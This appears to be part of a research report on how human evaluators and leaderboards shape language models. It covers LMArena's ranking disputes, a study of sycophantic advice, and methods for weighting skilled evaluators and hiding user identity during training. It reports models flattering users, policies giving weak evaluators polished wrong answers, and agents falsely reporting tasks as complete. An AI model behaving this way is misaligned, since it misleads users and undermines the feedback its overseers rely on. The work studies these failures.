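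Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. Arena tells visitors in its *FAQ* that their feedback "can directly influence which models move forward". In 2025, LMArena wrote that users' preferences had already changed how developers trained models and which they released. These are the company's own claims about its importance, but they describe the same kind of selection as OpenAI's A/B test, with volunteers as the voters.

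In April 2025, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in the public ranking. The votes for this model helped to advertise Llama 4, although it differed from the version people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the publicly available version to the site and changed its rules.

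Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site's rules gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. Its data covered two million comparisons and 243 models. A company could test many private variants and publish only the best score. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 in a single month before releasing Llama 4. It also found that Google's and OpenAI's models had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%.

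Arena data is useful for training. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on questions like those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They call this overfitting to the leaderboard, but we can't tell from the win rate alone whether the answers became more correct or only closer to what the site's users prefer.

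"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that LMArena publish every score, limit each company to a few private variants at a time (three, for example), retire models from different kinds of developer at equal rates, show models to users more evenly and announce which models it removes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena's operators also have an interest, because they sell evaluations to AI developers.

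LMArena defends private testing as a way for developers to learn what people want before a release. It shows new and popular models more often because visitors want to try them and because new models need votes quickly. It also points out that about 70% of each month's questions are new, so a model cannot memorise the test however many variants a developer tries. LMArena thinks it is good to help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences".

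New questions prevent memorisation, but voters can apply the same tastes to any question. Some of the winner's lead among 27 variants will be luck, and this part disappears as new votes come in after the release. Any lead from tone or formatting remains, because the new voters like the same things. Publishing every private score would show how much testing preceded a result, but would not change what voters reward.

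LMArena also says that its unpaid voters include subject-matter experts whom labelling companies could not hire. This may well be true, but LMArena doesn't say how many experts vote, and the main ranking gives their votes the same weight as anyone else's.

Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, based partly on user behaviour such as downloading the resulting files or showing disapproval. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. Some of these measures still depend on what users notice. For example, a user may download a spreadsheet without noticing that a formula is wrong.

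### Rankings from expert-level questions

If skilled voters want different things from the public, a ranking based on skilled voters' votes should differ from the public's. The site's first step towards such a ranking was to filter questions rather than voters. For the category described in LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), a Llama model labelled more than a million questions by criteria such as complexity and the need for technical accuracy. Ordinary users' votes still decided which model won.

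In November 2025, the site launched Arena Expert, a ranking that it says uses only the hardest questions from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the two rankings for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control.

| Model | General rating | Expert rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

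By the Elo formula, Grok would win 51% of its comparisons with Claude in the general ranking, but Claude would win 65% in the expert ranking. A company choosing between them would therefore pick a different model depending on which ranking it used. ChatGPT-4o-latest also did 18 points worse in the expert ranking.

Arena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. The comparison can't establish this, because the questions changed along with the voters. Hard questions reveal differences in ability that easy ones hide, and even an unskilled voter may notice that one program runs and the other crashes. Models that reason at length before answering had a median gain of 15 points in the expert ranking, while the others had a median loss of 9. This fits the idea that harder questions reward more capable models, but Claude Opus 4.5 is evidence against it, having gained 85 points without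 extended reasoning and 52 with it.

Arena also does not explain how it identifies expert users. Someone who asks a difficult question about tax law may be a tax lawyer or a taxpayer, and the taxpayer may be unable to judge the answer. The comparison also includes no check of which answers were correct. Separating the effect of voters' skill from that of question difficulty would require both groups to judge the same pairs of answers, as in the controlled comparisons of experts and lay people. Scale Labs, which runs a rival voting site called Showdown, may be better placed to try this because it takes users' professions from the job titles on their résumés.

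### Who prefers flattering advice?

OpenAI's A/B test and Arena's rankings show which model people liked, but not how much of their approval came from flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026).

They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people on the internet endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side, while the models did so about 87% of the time. The study's summary says the models affirmed users "49% more often", but that number is based on differences in percentage points. The models also sided with the user in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

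Two of the experiments asked participants to imagine themselves in one of four such Reddit disputes. Each participant read one reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded neutral or friendly, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI. In the last experiment, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

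The table shows the estimated effect of receiving the sycophantic version, in points on scales that go up to seven.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
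| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants preferred and trusted the sycophantic model, which made them less willing to apologise. The preference was modest. If a random user of each model rated it, the sycophantic model would get the higher rating about 59% of the time, an estimate based on the margin of error in the live chat. But an A/B test with about 300 users can detect a difference of this size, so a developer who chose between the two models by their ratings would almost certainly release the sycophantic one.

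The study compared a flattering model with one that told people they were wrong, which is not quite the choice developers usually face. Someone might rate flattery above condemnation and still prefer a balanced reply to both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. For the live chat, they also deliberately chose conflicts in which either side could have a reasonable case, so the disapproving model was not necessarily more accurate. The imagined disputes are better evidence of a preference for bad advice, because the community had judged the writer to be at fault.

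The preference could reflect taste or a lack of skill. Participants often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests many had not noticed its bias. They might have rated it lower if they had known about its instructions. The researchers revealed the instructions only after collecting the ratings, so the study cannot show how many people would have done so.

Experience with AI did not measurably change the preference for the sycophantic version. The researchers recorded how often participants used AI, how many AI models they had heard of and used, and what they thought of AI, as well as their age, gender, race and personality. After correction for the number of tests, none of these traits significantly changed how much more people liked, trusted or wanted to return to the sycophantic version. The detailed tables in an earlier version of the paper, Cheng (2025),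 cover two of the three experiments and do not include education, so the study does not show whether education makes a difference.

Failing to find a significant difference also does not show that the groups were the same. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect the overall effect of sycophancy, and detecting a moderate difference between groups takes many more people. Experience with AI is a poor measure of skill at judging advice about a family quarrel.

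In the experiment that varied tone, people who had used more AI models trusted the AI slightly less and were less inclined to return to it. But this difference was about the same for both versions, so their votes would still have favoured the sycophantic one.

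## Giving skilled evaluators more weight

When every vote counts equally, weak evaluators can outvote strong ones. Expert weighting is meant to prevent this by giving more weight to the votes of more skilled evaluators. It works well if a developer knows how skilled each evaluator is and if the evaluators' mistakes are independent. In practice, developers usually have to estimate skill, often from the same votes they want to weight, and weak evaluators share many of their mistakes.

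### What an expert's vote is worth

Suppose several evaluators vote on whether an answer is correct, and that before the vote it is equally likely to be correct or not. Each evaluator is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by *a*/(1 − *a*), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the best rule is to add up the votes with the weights

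$$w = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a lay person who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The expert counts for about 5.4 lay people, so she can outvote five who all disagree with her, but not six. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because her "no" is evidence for "yes".

Lay people seldom all agree, so it takes far more than six of them to replace an expert. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of about 40 of them is as accurate as one expert.

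A single accuracy figure can also obscure differences between how informative an evaluator's approvals and rejections are. The weak evaluator in this report's first example accepted 80% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. Her approval multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, while her rejection divides them by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. On the logarithmic scale, her rejections should get about twice the weight of her approvals.

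The rule fails when evaluators share errors, because it counts the same evidence several times. If six lay people have all read the same false claim and always vote alike, their six votes carry only as much information as one. When they disagree with the expert, the rule gives them a 56% chance of being right, but the correct figure is 14%.

A shared preference for polished answers does more damage, since it makes weak evaluators worse than chance on some comparisons. In the earlier model of pooled ratings, a weak evaluator chose correctly 65% of the time when two answers were equally polished, but only 20% of the time when the wrong one was more polished. If the wrong answer is more polished in one comparison in nine, she is right 60% of the time overall and gets a weight of 0.41, although her weight on those comparisons should be −1.39.

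Even so, weighting helps. If all votes count equally, the polished wrong answer wins once weak evaluators supply more than 57% of the ratings, but log-odds weights raise that threshold to 88%. This assumes that the developer knows each evaluator's overall accuracy.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

Agreement between evaluators can reveal their accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. If two evaluators make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, and each is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, their rate of agreement satisfies

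$$2\,\text{agree}_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

An expert with 90% accuracy agrees with a lay person with 60% accuracy 58% of the time, while two such lay people agree with each other 52% of the time. For one expert and two lay people, the three pairwise agreement rates give three equations in the three unknown accuracies, and solving them gives 90%, 60% and 60%. Accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% fit equally well, so the method also requires assuming that evaluators are mostly right.

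Dawid and Skene published a more general procedure in 1979. It works as follows:

1. For each item, take the share of votes for each label as a first estimate of how likely that label is to be correct.
2. Treat these estimates as the truth and work out how often each evaluator gives each label when a particular label is correct. The resulting table is the evaluator's confusion matrix.
3. Use the confusion matrices and Bayes' rule to recalculate how likely each label is for each item. Evaluators who seemed accurate in step 2 now count for more.
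4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If each evaluator has a single accuracy instead of a full matrix, the first round in the example above estimates 72% for the expert and 70% for each of the two lay people. The expert's votes then count for slightly more, which lowers the lay people's estimated accuracy in the next round. Given enough votes, the estimates gradually move to 90% for the expert and 60% for each lay person.

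The procedure needs several votes on the same item, but preference datasets commonly have only one per item, as Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *REALM*. The procedure also usually reduces the votes to one label per item before training, so any mistakes in those labels become part of the training data.

### Learning skill during training

REALM avoids both limits by estimating each evaluator's expertise while it trains the language model. It treats a label as coming partly from knowledge and partly from guesswork:

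$$P(\text{evaluator } i \text{ gives label } y) = e_i\,P_\theta(y) + \frac{1-e_i}{K}$$

Here P_θ is the model's probability for the label, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *e* is the evaluator's expertise, from 0 for guessing to 1. Training adjusts the model and all the expertise values together. Suppose there are four possible labels and the model gives an evaluator's label a probability of 50%. The label has 95% of its normal effect on the model if her expertise is 0.9, but only 18% if it is 0.1. Because every evaluator's labels train the same model, they can be compared even if no two evaluators rated the same item.

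Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets labeled by real people. The tasks were to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions (WikiAttack), grade comments from Wikipedia discussions as toxic, neutral or healthy (WikiToxicity), decide whether a sentence from a film review was positive (SentPolarity), and name the emotion in a Reddit comment (GoEmotions). The table shows the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model trained on all the labels for each item.

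| Dataset | Ordinary training on all labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| WikiToxicity | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| SentPolarity | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| GoEmotions | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

REALM beat majority vote by 2.6 to 8.6 points on the first three datasets. On GoEmotions, where trained raters were about equally reliable, it made no difference. With only one label per item, it still beat ordinary training by 7.7 points on WikiAttack, 4.1 on WikiToxicity and 2.8 on SentPolarity.

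The researchers built each pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels, such as the top and bottom 150 for WikiAttack. An ordinary crowd has more people between these extremes, so weighting would probably help less there.

They also simulated evaluators for multiple-choice questions. In the hardest setting, one evaluator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the largest model reached 76% accuracy with REALM and 26% with ordinary training. The paper calls the two poor evaluators "near-random", but PIQA questions have only two options, so evaluators who are right 10% of the time do much worse than chance.

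REALM probably succeeded against this majority because of what the model already knew. If the model leaned towards the right answers before training, the one good evaluator would have agreed with it most and gained influence. A result on PIQA supports this explanation. A smaller model did well there only when the expertise values changed fast enough to take effect before the model learned the errors. When they changed more slowly, accuracy was about 40% instead of 66%. Prior knowledge would not help in this way if the model shared the crowd's misconception.

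REALM learns from labels, not from comparisons between answers. It needs a fixed list of options, which open-ended writing does not have. Asking evaluators to choose between two answers would provide such a list, but REALM's estimates of expertise are least accurate when there are only two options. On the two-option dataset PIQA, it gave the evaluator who was right 90% of the time an expertise of only 0.28.

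### Weighting preference comparisons

In preference training, a developer can give skilled evaluators' votes more weight or send those evaluators more of the questions. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the second approach on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. They used four artificial evaluators, each reliable for only part of the range of behaviour, and compared asking a random evaluator with asking the one most reliable on each pair.

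| Evaluator asked | Final reward, pole balancing | Final reward, walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 396 | 259 |
| Most reliable on that pair | 756 | 890 |

These are averages of only five runs. Results for the pole task varied widely, with standard deviations of about 335, so the walking results are much stronger evidence. The researchers gave the algorithm each evaluator's true reliability, which real developers do not have, so the experiment shows how much good selection could help but does not show how developers could achieve it.

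A less reliable evaluator is sometimes more informative than a more reliable one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains that a perfect evaluator always chooses the better option, whether it is slightly or vastly better. A less reliable evaluator makes more mistakes when the options are close, so how often she errs indicates the size of the difference. In the standard model with β = 1, she picks the better answer 62% of the time if it leads by half a point and 88% of the time if it leads by two points.

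Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, built this idea into an algorithm that decides when to ask for feedback and whom to ask. They tested it on simulated recommendations of research papers, with three professors whose judgments ranged from random to almost perfect. The algorithm earned more reward when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random, in which case it typically failed to find the best conference to recommend.

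Unreliable evaluators have this advantage only if their mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in quality grows. A weak evaluator who judges by polish reveals the size of the difference in polish rather than in quality. Both studies also assume that all evaluators want the same thing.

Other methods keep the existing votes and change how much each one affects training. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* introduces reliability-aware preference learning, which adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an evaluator's feedback on a comparison is likely to match her true preferences. If a question is too hard for her, her vote should move the scores very little, and the reward model learns more from comparisons she could judge. In a test with unreliable feedback, preference models trained this way gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained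 with existing methods.

*RE-PO* (2025) applies Dawid and Skene's approach to preference votes. It alternates between estimating the chance that each vote is correct and training the language model with votes weighted by that chance. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues criticize standard methods for treating highly disputed pairs the same as unanimous ones, and propose a method that accounts for reliability.

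#### Inverting a vote

Some evaluators might be so consistently wrong that a developer could learn from the opposite of what they choose. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each evaluator *k* a trust value *t* between −1 and 1:

$$P_k(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(t_k\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

The method learns a trust value for each evaluator along with the rewards. A positive value means the method follows the evaluator's votes, a value near zero means it ignores them, and a negative value means it inverts them.

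Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same. It is therefore impossible to tell from the votes alone whether three evaluators are reliable and one favours the worse option, or the reverse. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and all evaluators equally trusted, so the first step of training weights every vote equally. In simulations, the method found the correct rewards in all 200 runs when three evaluators were reliable and one favoured the worse option, but in none when only one was reliable and the other three favoured the worse option.

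When most evaluators were reliable, the method also improved behaviour on simulated robot tasks. In one task, with one saboteur among four evaluators, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with roughly half that for the best rival method. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded every time.

Weak evaluators of chatbots rarely behave like these saboteurs, since they go wrong mainly when a bad answer is more appealing than a good one. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an evaluator who reversed her preferences only some of the time, her trust value ended up near zero or slightly positive. Because the method gives each person a single trust value, it cannot follow her on some comparisons and invert her votes on others.

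### When most evaluators share a mistake

Methods based on agreement can wrongly identify the majority as the experts. Suppose a group has one strong evaluator and two weak ones, and a shared taste for polish sways the weak evaluators in one comparison out of nine. Their agreement with each other rises from 52% to 56%, while each still agrees with the strong evaluator 58% of the time.

The agreement formula then puts the expert's accuracy at 73% and each weak evaluator's at 67%, although the true figures are 90% and 60%. The expert counts as much as 1.4 weak evaluators rather than 5.4. The polished wrong answer wins once weak evaluators supply 65% of the ratings instead of 88%. Weighting loses most of its benefit, even though the evaluators share a bias on only a small part of the data.

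If the bias affects every comparison on some topic, the method rates the weak evaluators above the expert. It estimates that the weak evaluators are right 80% of the time, when they are actually right 20% of the time, and that the expert is right 10% of the time. A method that can invert votes would then invert the expert's votes.

Ziegler and colleagues' early data on Reddit summaries, where the paid raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers, show how this could happen with real people. With the formula adjusted for four options, the estimated accuracies in a group of two raters and one researcher would be about 65% for each rater and 50% for the researcher. On cheerful prose, where the raters' errors looked more random, the same calculation gives 56% for the raters and 71% for the researcher. The margins of error are wide. Adding a second researcher would help, since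 the researchers agreed with each other most of all.

Ghiasvand and colleagues saw Dawid–Skene fail in this way in their simulations. With one reliable evaluator and two unreliable ones on a four-option science test, a model trained on Dawid–Skene's labels scored 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on all the votes without weighting scored 45%.

#### Questions with known answers

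A developer can avoid relying on the majority by mixing in questions whose answers are already known. The evaluator's score on them gives a direct estimate of her skill. Freedman and colleagues derive a similar estimate for preferences. If every evaluator compares the same two options and *P* is how often one of them picks the worse option, her reliability is proportional to

$$\hat{\beta} = \log\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

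Since 1 − *P* is the evaluator's accuracy, this is the same as the log-odds weight. Calculating it requires knowing which option is worse, or at least assuming that the majority knows.

Test questions have to include the kinds of wrong answers that mislead evaluators. If both answers in every test pair are equally polished, the weak evaluator scores 65% and seems mildly useful. If some pairs have a polished wrong answer and a plain correct one, she scores about 20% on those, which reveals her bias toward polish. The developer can then ignore her votes on similar pairs while still using them elsewhere.

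Estimating an evaluator's accuracy well takes many questions. On a 50-question test, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 60% will often score anywhere from 53% to 67%. Evaluators may also recognise test questions and take more care over them. Essays, advice and new research problems often have no known answer, so a developer has to assume that skill on checkable questions carries over to them.

### Skill on different topics, and its price

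A single weight per evaluator is too crude when a doctor rates both medical advice and computer code. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) describes a method that groups questions by their features and learns how to use the experts' advice separately for each group. The method learns from the results of earlier decisions, which provide an outside check that preference votes lack.

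One version of REALM gives each evaluator a separate expertise value for each task. In a simulation with three evaluators and three question sets, each evaluator was reliable on a different set, so discarding any evaluator entirely would have lost useful information. The largest model reached 61.4% accuracy with this version and 54.9% with ordinary training.

Finer divisions leave less data for each estimate. An evaluator with 200 ratings spread over ten topics has only 20 on each, too few to distinguish 60% accuracy from 70%. Some comparisons also span more than one specialty. In the experiments by Daniels-Koch and Freedman, no evaluator was reliable on pairs that mixed different kinds of behaviour. Choosing more similar pairs raised the reward for walking from 890 to 950 but lowered it for pole balancing from 756 to 580, possibly because many of the similar pairs carried little information.

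Experts also cost more. If evaluators' errors are independent, hiring an expert who is 90% accurate makes sense as long as she costs less than about 40 lay people who are each 60% accurate. She is worth paying even more for on questions where the lay people share a bias.

When the budget is limited, it is often better to save expensive checks for the decisions they could change. Freedman and colleagues tested this in a simulated vaccine trial, where the evaluators were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test costing $42 and a laboratory test costing $62. Their algorithm identified the best vaccine using fewer tests than methods with a fixed testing period. A strategy that never tested anyone scored slightly higher during the trial because it paid for no tests, but it never identified the best vaccine. Skipping expert checks in preference training is tempting for the same reason, since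 it saves money immediately and the errors appear later.

### Whose taste counts

Giving experts more weight could also impose their taste on everyone else. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, creative-writing graduates and general readers disagreed about the prompted models' prose, so counting each graduate as five readers would give most readers prose they like less. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, crowd workers' ratings of emotional support were often closer than the experts' ratings to those of the recipients.

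A method that estimates skill from the votes may still treat an unusual preference as an error. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated reliability could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so that the algorithm asks some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness limits on whom the algorithm asks. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead assume that people who judge robot movements may apply different criteria. They train a reward model to learn several patterns of preference and combine them, rather than deciding which evaluators are right.

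A reasonable reply to the objection is to weight votes by skill only on correctness. A developer could ask evaluators separately whether an answer is right and whether they like how it reads. It would then give experts more weight on the first question and all evaluators equal weight on the second, with style deciding only between answers judged correct. In the earlier three-answer example, weak evaluators would get the polished correct answer instead of the polished wrong one, losing five points of approval but keeping the tone they prefer.

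Judgments of fact are harder to separate from judgments of taste when a vote records only one overall preference, such as a thumbs-up. Even when evaluators answer a separate question about each, a response's polish may influence their judgment of its correctness. And on some subjects, such as how blunt a doctor should be about a poor prognosis, people disagree about whether the question is one of fact or taste, so whoever classifies the question also decides whether experts get extra influence over it.

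### Experts re-scoring other users' conversations

Weighting is also limited when the policy can identify its evaluators. If the policy treats weak users separately, experts' votes on their own conversations affect only the answers that experts get. Giving those votes even a hundred times the weight doesn't change the reward the policy earns from weak users. To change that reward, experts would have to rate the answers that weak users receive.

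A developer could send a random share *p* of weak users' conversations to strong evaluators and replace the users' scores with theirs. In the three-answer example, weak users approve the polished correct answer 85% of the time and the polished wrong one 90% of the time, while strong evaluators approve them 88% and 30% of the time. The average scores become

$$\text{correct: } 0.85+0.03p \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } 0.90-0.60p$$

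The correct and wrong answers are equally preferred overall when the experts' share, *p*, is 0.05/0.63, or about 8%. A small share is enough because weak users prefer the wrong answer by only five points, while experts prefer the correct one by 58.

The developer can also count each expert score *m* times. If weak users prefer the wrong answer by *g* and experts prefer the correct one by *d*, the share needed is

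$$p = \frac{g}{g+m\,d}$$

With each expert score counted ten times, this falls to 0.05/5.85, or about 0.9%. For a million conversations, the developer would need about 8,500 expert scores instead of 79,000. The shares rise quickly if the experts often miss the error:

| Experts' approval of the wrong answer | Share to re-score, equal weight | Share to re-score, tenfold weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.9% | 0.9% |
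| 60% | 15.2% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 38.5% | 5.9% |

If experts approve the wrong answer as often as the correct one, no amount of re-scoring will make the correct answer score higher. The scheme also fails if the policy can tell which conversations experts will re-score, since it could then behave well only in those.

These shares only remove the wrong answer's advantage. A developer who wants that answer to become rare needs more re-scoring or a higher weight on each expert score. Suppose the policy starts equally likely to give either polished answer and the drift penalty τ is 0.1. With equal weights, the policy still gives the wrong answer half the time at 8% re-scoring, about a third of the time at 20%, and about 7% of the time at 50%. Raising the weight of each expert score achieves the same with fewer scores, but it also magnifies the experts' mistakes. One careless expert then counts as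 much as ten users.

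## Hiding the evaluator from the model

Expert weighting does little to help weak users if the policy can recognise them. Evaluator-blind training tries to prevent this recognition or make it useless. A developer can delete information about the user, break the link between the user and the score, or penalise the policy for treating users differently.

### Deleting clues and changing the scorer

The most direct design deletes the user's name, stored memories and stated background from the policy's input. Such details make models more agreeable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, counting agreement only where a reply should have corrected or qualified the user's claim. Putting a user profile directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context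 Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* links stored memory profiles to 45% more agreement in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% more in Claude Sonnet 4, but reports no significant change in GPT 5.1.

A developer could hide the profile only while training on votes, so that the policy cannot learn to link particular profiles with particular votes. The developer could then restore the profile in ordinary use, where it may contain important information such as a drug allergy.

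Deleting information about the user doesn't remove what she reveals in her own message. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), sycophancy came mainly from the user's stated opinion, and her stated expertise had a negligible effect. Such an opinion is often part of the question itself. When Williams and colleagues removed the background notes on their simulated users, the policy could still identify the gameable users from their messages. Another program could rewrite the question so that "I think the answer is X" becomes "someone thinks the answer is X". According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), earlier work found less sycophancy with third-person wording.

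Another design leaves the policy's input unchanged and has someone other than the user score the conversation. For example, experts might re-score weak users' conversations. If the new scorer is a reward model, information about the user may need to be hidden from it too. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gave three reward models the same answers with different descriptions of the user. The descriptions explained 7% to 30% of the variation in scores. When the user was described as distressed and vulnerable, the answers got their highest scores from one model and their lowest from another.

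A difference in how a reward model scores groups doesn't always affect training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined a public reward model that scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described someone as white or male. The paper's training method compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so a constant bonus cancels out. But the reward model also gave answers a smaller bonus, 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, when it scored them under the prompt they were generated from. This bonus doesn't cancel out, and it rewards a policy for fitting its answers to the group.

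The developer can also draw the scorer at random after the policy has written its answer. If evaluator *k* is drawn with probability *w* and approves answer *a* at rate *A*, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(a)] = \sum_k w_k\,A_k(a)$$

If the developer draws the evaluator at random after the policy answers, and the probabilities don't depend on anything in the policy's input, the policy gains nothing by recognising the user. Drawing the evaluator late is not enough by itself. If doctors always grade medical questions, a policy can learn this even when the developer picks the particular doctor afterwards. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training AI agents, uses a related defence. It draws the judge's prompt at random on each call so that a policy can't fit one fixed prompt. The judge itself stays the same, so a policy could still exploit any of its errors that don't depend on the prompt.

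A stranger is also a worse judge of some things than the user. The stranger can check whether an explanation is correct, but the user knows better whether it made sense.

### A penalty for treating users differently

The developer can instead give the policy two versions of a prompt that differ only in the description of the user, *u* and *u′*, and penalise differences between its answers. For a question *q*, training then maximises

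$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid q,u]+\mathbb{E}[R\mid q,u']\big)-\lambda\,D_{\text{JS}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q,u),\,\pi(\cdot\mid q,u')\big)$$

where *R* is the usual reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each answer distribution, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

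The divergence is zero if each answer goes to both users equally often, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 if they never get the same answer. In the earlier three-answer example with a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, weak evaluators got the polished wrong answer about 60% of the time and strong ones almost never. The divergence between the two groups is 0.35, about half the maximum.

A modest drift penalty would stop the targeting in that example. Giving a weak evaluator the polished wrong answer instead of the polished correct one raises her approval by 0.05 but adds 0.69λ to the drift penalty. Any λ above about 0.07 therefore makes the polished correct answer the best choice for both groups.

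Demir and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind for race and gender. Their starting model, which had 4 billion parameters and was trained on requests that mentioned no people, treated the groups almost alike. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made its answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups. Since nobody can list every possible answer, they applied the penalty to the model's predictions of each next token.

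The penalised model did well on multiple-choice tests of equal treatment. But its longer answers to white and Black users began alike and then diverged, since small differences at each token can add up over several hundred tokens. When asked how to reach a savings goal, the model told a white user that race had no bearing on it, but told a Black user, citing unnamed research, that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster.

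The researchers therefore also tried comparing the answers' rewards instead of their wording. One version penalises the gap between the average rewards for the two prompts, μ and μ′:

$$\tfrac12(\mu-\mu')^2$$

The penalty would not detect a model that tailors its answers to the evaluator's skill. In the three-answer example, weak evaluators approve the polished wrong answer 90% of the time, and strong evaluators approve the plain correct one 90% of the time. A model that gives each group the answer it tends to approve earns the same average reward from both, so the penalty is zero even though the weak evaluators get wrong answers.

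A better version scores both groups' answers under the same prompt. Weak evaluators approve the first answer 90% of the time and the second 60% of the time, while strong evaluators approve the first 30% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The gaps of 0.3 and 0.6 give a penalty of 0.225, so this version now penalizes targeting. In the experiments by Demir and colleagues, language-model judges rated its open-ended answers the best.

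All the penalties slowed the growth of group differences, but none stopped it. When requests for which race or gender did matter were mixed in, one measure of unequal treatment ended as high as it did with no penalty.

No published experiment appears to have applied such a penalty to signs of an evaluator's skill. No one seems to have trained one policy with information about its evaluators and another without it, and then compared which users got wrong answers. The case for blinding as a remedy for targeting therefore rests on theory and on tests of related problems.

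### Training models to ignore the user's opinion

Most of those tests concern sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) wrote training examples in which a user with a PhD agreed or disagreed with a claim, regardless of whether the claim was true. The target answer was always correct, so neither the user's opinion nor the PhD helped predict it.

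After this training, Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions on questions without a correct answer 4.7% to 10% less often. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, began agreeing with these users every time. The researchers had removed the claims each model got wrong from its training data, because a model that doesn't know the truth can't learn that truth is independent of the user's opinion. Without this step, a 62-billion-parameter model also behaved erratically. The researchers suspect that even after this step, the smallest model was guessing whether the remaining claims were true.

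Consistency training needs no answer key. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first had a model answer a plain question. They then added a line in which the user favoured a wrong option and trained the model to give its original answer, *y*, anyway:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(y \mid \text{question with the user's opinion})$$

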